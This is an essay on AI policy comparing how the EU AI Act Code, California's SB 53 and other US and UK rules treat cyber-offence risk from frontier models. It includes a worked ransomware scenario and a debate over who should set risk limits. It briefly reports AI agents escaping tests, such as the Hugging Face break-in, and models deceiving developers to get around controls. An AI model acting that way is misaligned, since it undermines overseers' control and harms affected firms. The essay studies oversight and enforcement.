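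Every signatory to the Code must assess four named risks, one of which is cyber offence. The Code describes this as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can create this risk by making attacks much easier for novices or by greatly increasing the damage attackers can do, for example by helping them reach more targets. The definition therefore covers skilled groups as well as novices, whereas most developers pay little attention to skilled groups in their own thresholds.

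Signatories must cover cyber risk in the framework they give to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. This still applies to Anthropic, which removed cyber risk from its own safety policy in February 2026. A company can use a separate document for this, as OpenAI does with its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur and models the paths that lead to it. The Code calls this "systemic risk modelling". According to its glossary, many people call it "threat modelling", but the Code avoids that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. These estimates can be numbers or labels such as "moderate", so the Code does not require a quantitative model like SaferAI's.

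The developer also defines risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. It would probably be hard to show that Google DeepMind's published cyber threshold is measurable, because it refers to "sufficient uplift" without specifying an attacker or a target.

Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to allow a safety margin for errors, such as a test that understates the model's abilities or a safeguard that attackers can bypass. If the risk is too high, the developer commits not to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It may have to restrict access or recall a model already on the market.

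The Code does not set a maximum risk. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that can take over a simulated corporate network. One considers the risk acceptable if its classifiers block 90 per cent of test attacks, while the other requires 99 per cent. Both could comply if they convincingly justified their figures to the AI Office. The AI Office can challenge either figure, but it has no legal limit to compare that figure with.

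The rules on testing are more specific. Testers have to match the skills and resources of the attackers in the scenario, so a low token limit would be hard to defend if the scenario involves a well-funded gang. Outside experts must also evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

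Signatories must also protect their models from theft by insiders and by groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. These threats match level OC3 on RAND's scale almost exactly. Signatories need to plan for attacks by states only if they expect such attacks.

### Proportionality in the Code

The Code's recitals, which explain its aims, state that risk assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risk. They apply this mainly to the degree of scrutiny, such as how much detail a company puts in its reports. Small companies may also comply in simpler ways.

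Many of the Code's commitments require "appropriate" measures, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Suitability and necessity are the first two parts of the EU's proportionality test. The definition omits the third part, balance, so a signatory does not have to show that a safeguard's benefits justify its burden on defenders.

The recitals partly make up for this by encouraging developers to find targeted methods that reduce a danger while preserving useful abilities. The Code also lists access for vetted users among its examples of safeguards. A company could therefore cite the Code to support a programme like OpenAI's Daybreak, but a security researcher excluded from the programme could not easily cite it to demand access.

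Another recital recognises the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data. Cyber misuse is such a risk. But the Code does not specify how much weight to give precaution when a restriction would also leave hospitals or small firms less able to defend themselves.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Companies had to comply from August 2025, but the AI Office did not gain its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists powers to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, but it prefers to start with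 a technical discussion with the company, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler also describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

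After the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November how many such incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that the companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing.

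These incidents may not fall under the AI Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the lawyers who read the Act more narrowly are right, the AI Office will have little power over a dangerous model that a company uses only for research. Signatories to the Code, however, also commit to managing risks during development.

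In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information. Four months after gaining its powers, it had announced no violations or fines, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will judge a company's cyber tiers.

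### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Either way, the harm must come from a "single incident".

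SB 53's definition also depends on what the model does. For biological and similar weapons, giving a person expert-level assistance is enough. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that helps a novice disable a power grid therefore generally falls outside the definition, although one that helps a novice make a biological weapon can fall under it. Most developers' cyber thresholds are based on two ideas, autonomous attacks and help for non-experts, and SB 53 covers only the first.

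A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and manages risks from using models internally. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it may weaken a threshold as long as it explains why. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

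The final law does not require an audit, only that a developer describe how it uses outside assessors and how far they were involved. An earlier version would have required audits, but not until 2030, to give a new industry of AI auditors time to develop, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm covered | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
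| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Who sets the thresholds | Developer, which must justify them to the AI Office | Developer |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Developer describes its approach |
| Who sees the framework | AI Office sees all of it; the public may get a summary | Public, with some redactions |
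| Deadline for reporting incidents | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

A California Legislature bill analysis confirms that the $1 million limit applies even when a company breaks its own framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

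The reporting rules also differ. Under the EU Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days. Under SB 53, the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have been a "critical safety incident", because it caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The main exception to this harm requirement is for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

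### A $1.2 billion ransomware wave

Suppose ransomware attacks involving a frontier model hit 2,000 firms and cost each one $600,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. The table shows how both sets of rules would likely apply to four versions of this scenario, though no court has yet interpreted the definitions.

| Version | A single incident? | Catastrophic harm under SB 53? | Cyber offence under the EU Code? |
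|---|---|---|---|
| Forty gangs use the model in separate attacks over a year | Probably not | No | Probably, if the attacks count as sophisticated |
| One gang directs the model and infects every firm through one malicious update | Probably | No | Yes |
| AI agents choose and attack the firms by themselves over a year | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably |
| AI agents infect every firm by themselves through one malicious update | Probably | Probably | Yes |

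The victims lose the same amount in all four cases, but only the last clearly resembles what SB 53 covers. SB 53 has no rule for when linked attacks count as a single incident. If investigators treated the wave as two campaigns that each caused $600 million in losses, neither would reach $1 billion.

In the second version, the definition excludes attacks directed by people. A ransomware campaign organised like the Claude espionage campaign, in which people chose the targets but the model did most of the work, would probably fall outside SB 53, however much damage it did.

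The type of loss also matters, because SB 53 counts damage to property, including intangible property. Encrypted files probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a week of lost sales or the wages of staff who restore the files would. In SaferAI's estimate for small firms, recovery costs made up about 80 per cent of the harm. If the same were true here and only the ransoms counted, the wave's qualifying losses would be $240 million.

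SB 53 is stricter about what a model should be compared with, which developers dispute. A developer can ignore the risk from information that people could already get from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook, but it is not enough that a rival's model gives out the same information. This prevents one form of risk creep. The rule covers only information, so it would rarely matter in a cyberattack that a model carries out itself.

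The EU Code sets no minimum amount of damage and does not require the damage to come from a single incident, so a developer should consider even the first version when it writes its scenarios. The developer would mainly be unsure whether the attacks count as "sophisticated", a word the Code does not define. Many simple attacks on poorly defended firms could cause enormous damage without being sophisticated. The EU rules also concern risks with a significant impact on the EU market, so a wave of attacks that hit only American firms might not qualify.

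If the wave happened, a signatory that knew or reasonably suspected its model was involved would have to report the breaches and investigate their causes. It might also have to repeat its risk assessment. Whether the $1.2 billion in damage made the risk unacceptable would depend on the criteria the company wrote and the AI Office's view of them. SB 53 also requires a company to report the fourth version, but sets no level of risk at which it must withdraw its model.

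### Other American rules

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures for deaths and damage as California's law. An earlier version was narrower because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For example, a 5 per cent chance of a $1.2 billion attack may be foreseeable and material, but few people would call the attack probable.

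Legislators elsewhere have introduced their own bills, including SB 315 in Illinois and HB 286 in Utah. The Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It failed after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

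Congress has not passed a comprehensive law. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

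*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US Senate draft would go further, imposing a duty of care on developers and letting the federal government block the release of unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory risk frameworks but considers the timing uncertain because a Republican president can still veto bills (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

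For now, the main federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Courts cannot enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and political pressure but no legal penalty.

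### Testing without a statute in the UK

The British government relies on AISI's technical expertise. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April and found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed. The minister Liz Kendall cited this result in an open letter urging businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, rehearse their response to attacks and consider insurance. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that she also pointed to a planned cyber security bill and new official guidance.

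This approach helps potential victims prepare, and AISI's results have given outsiders some of the best public evidence on cyber capabilities. But AISI cannot order a developer to add a safeguard or delay a release. It also depends on companies to give it early access, which they could withdraw if its findings became too damaging to them.

The EU has almost the opposite problem. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the Code, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to copy AISI's recruitment methods, including much higher pay. They pointed out that AISI attracted leading specialists even though it has no regulation to enforce. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a later report by the organisation Pour Demain that also judged the Office's planned staff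 and budget inadequate.

### The case for letting developers decide

Developers know their models better than anyone. They see test results first and can change a safeguard within days, while a legislature may need years to change a law. The experts who led the EU Code's drafting suggested reviewing it about every two years. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it will grow about 34-fold between reviews. Any ability that legislators set as a legal threshold could soon be common.

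This is a good reason to let developers choose tests and design safeguards, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much harm is acceptable. Technical knowledge of a model does not establish how much ransomware damage other people should have to tolerate. Virkkunen's complaint also suggests that developers may know less about their own agents than the argument assumes.

Independent researchers have found little evidence of checks on these decisions within companies. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit risk limit still sets one through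 its choice of safeguards, but in a form that outsiders cannot easily examine.

California's SB 53 could make AI companies' safety commitments vaguer. The law fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer might recommend promising "appropriate" safeguards, which is almost impossible to violate, rather than promising to block 99 per cent of test attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

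### The case for regulators

The strongest argument for public regulation is that the victims of a cyberattack bear most of the losses but have no say in the developer's decision. Elected legislators answer to both developers and victims, at least in their own country.

Regulators can also bind competing developers at the same time. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause partly because its rivals might not pause too. A rule that applied to every developer in a market would remove much of that concern, but it would not stop a foreign company from publishing an open-weight model.

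But a regulator may lack the staff or information to set a sensible limit. The AI Office learned of some incidents from journalists, and estimates of cyber losses are not yet precise enough to support a strict numerical limit. Political pressure can also influence regulators. Bloomberg notes that formal EU proceedings could increase tensions with President Trump, who has accused the EU of targeting American companies with its technology laws.

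Lawmakers also have to settle which level of government should set the limits. At a debate in December, Fiefia argued that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, warned that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Although Schruers represents companies that would have to comply, one national limit makes more sense here than 50 separate ones because a large cyberattack rarely stops at a state border.

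### Outside auditors

Legislators, developers, auditors and regulators could each handle the part of the decision they are best placed to make. Legislators would decide which harms count and how cautious developers must be. Each developer would propose thresholds and safeguards, outside auditors would check them, and a regulator could reject them. The EU comes closest to this, since the AI Office reads each company's full justification and can require changes. Sharing the decision seems better than leaving it entirely to companies or to government, because companies could update their tests quickly but wouldn't have the final say on how much risk other people bear.

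The value of an audit depends on what the auditor checks. Under California's abandoned proposal, auditors would have checked whether companies had followed their own safety protocols. A company could pass such an audit even if its protocols allowed a model to help criminals attack thousands of firms. To detect that problem, the auditor would also have to judge whether the company's threat model was realistic and whether the safeguards would stop the attackers it described.

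Auditors also need independence, access and control over what they examine. The EU Code excludes evaluators who depend financially on the company and requires companies to give outside testers a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but the company still chooses who evaluates the model before release. The company can also limit the scope, as OpenAI did when it left the warnings of May and June out of the Hugging Face investigation. An auditor with the right to choose which records to examine could have asked why staff let the tests continue.

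There may not be enough qualified auditors for such work. Under the EU Code, evaluators are expected to have both cybersecurity expertise and experience testing AI models, and to protect commercial secrets. California's legislators once thought the auditing industry would need until 2030 to develop. Until it does, regulators will probably have to build some of this expertise themselves or rely on institutes such as AISI.
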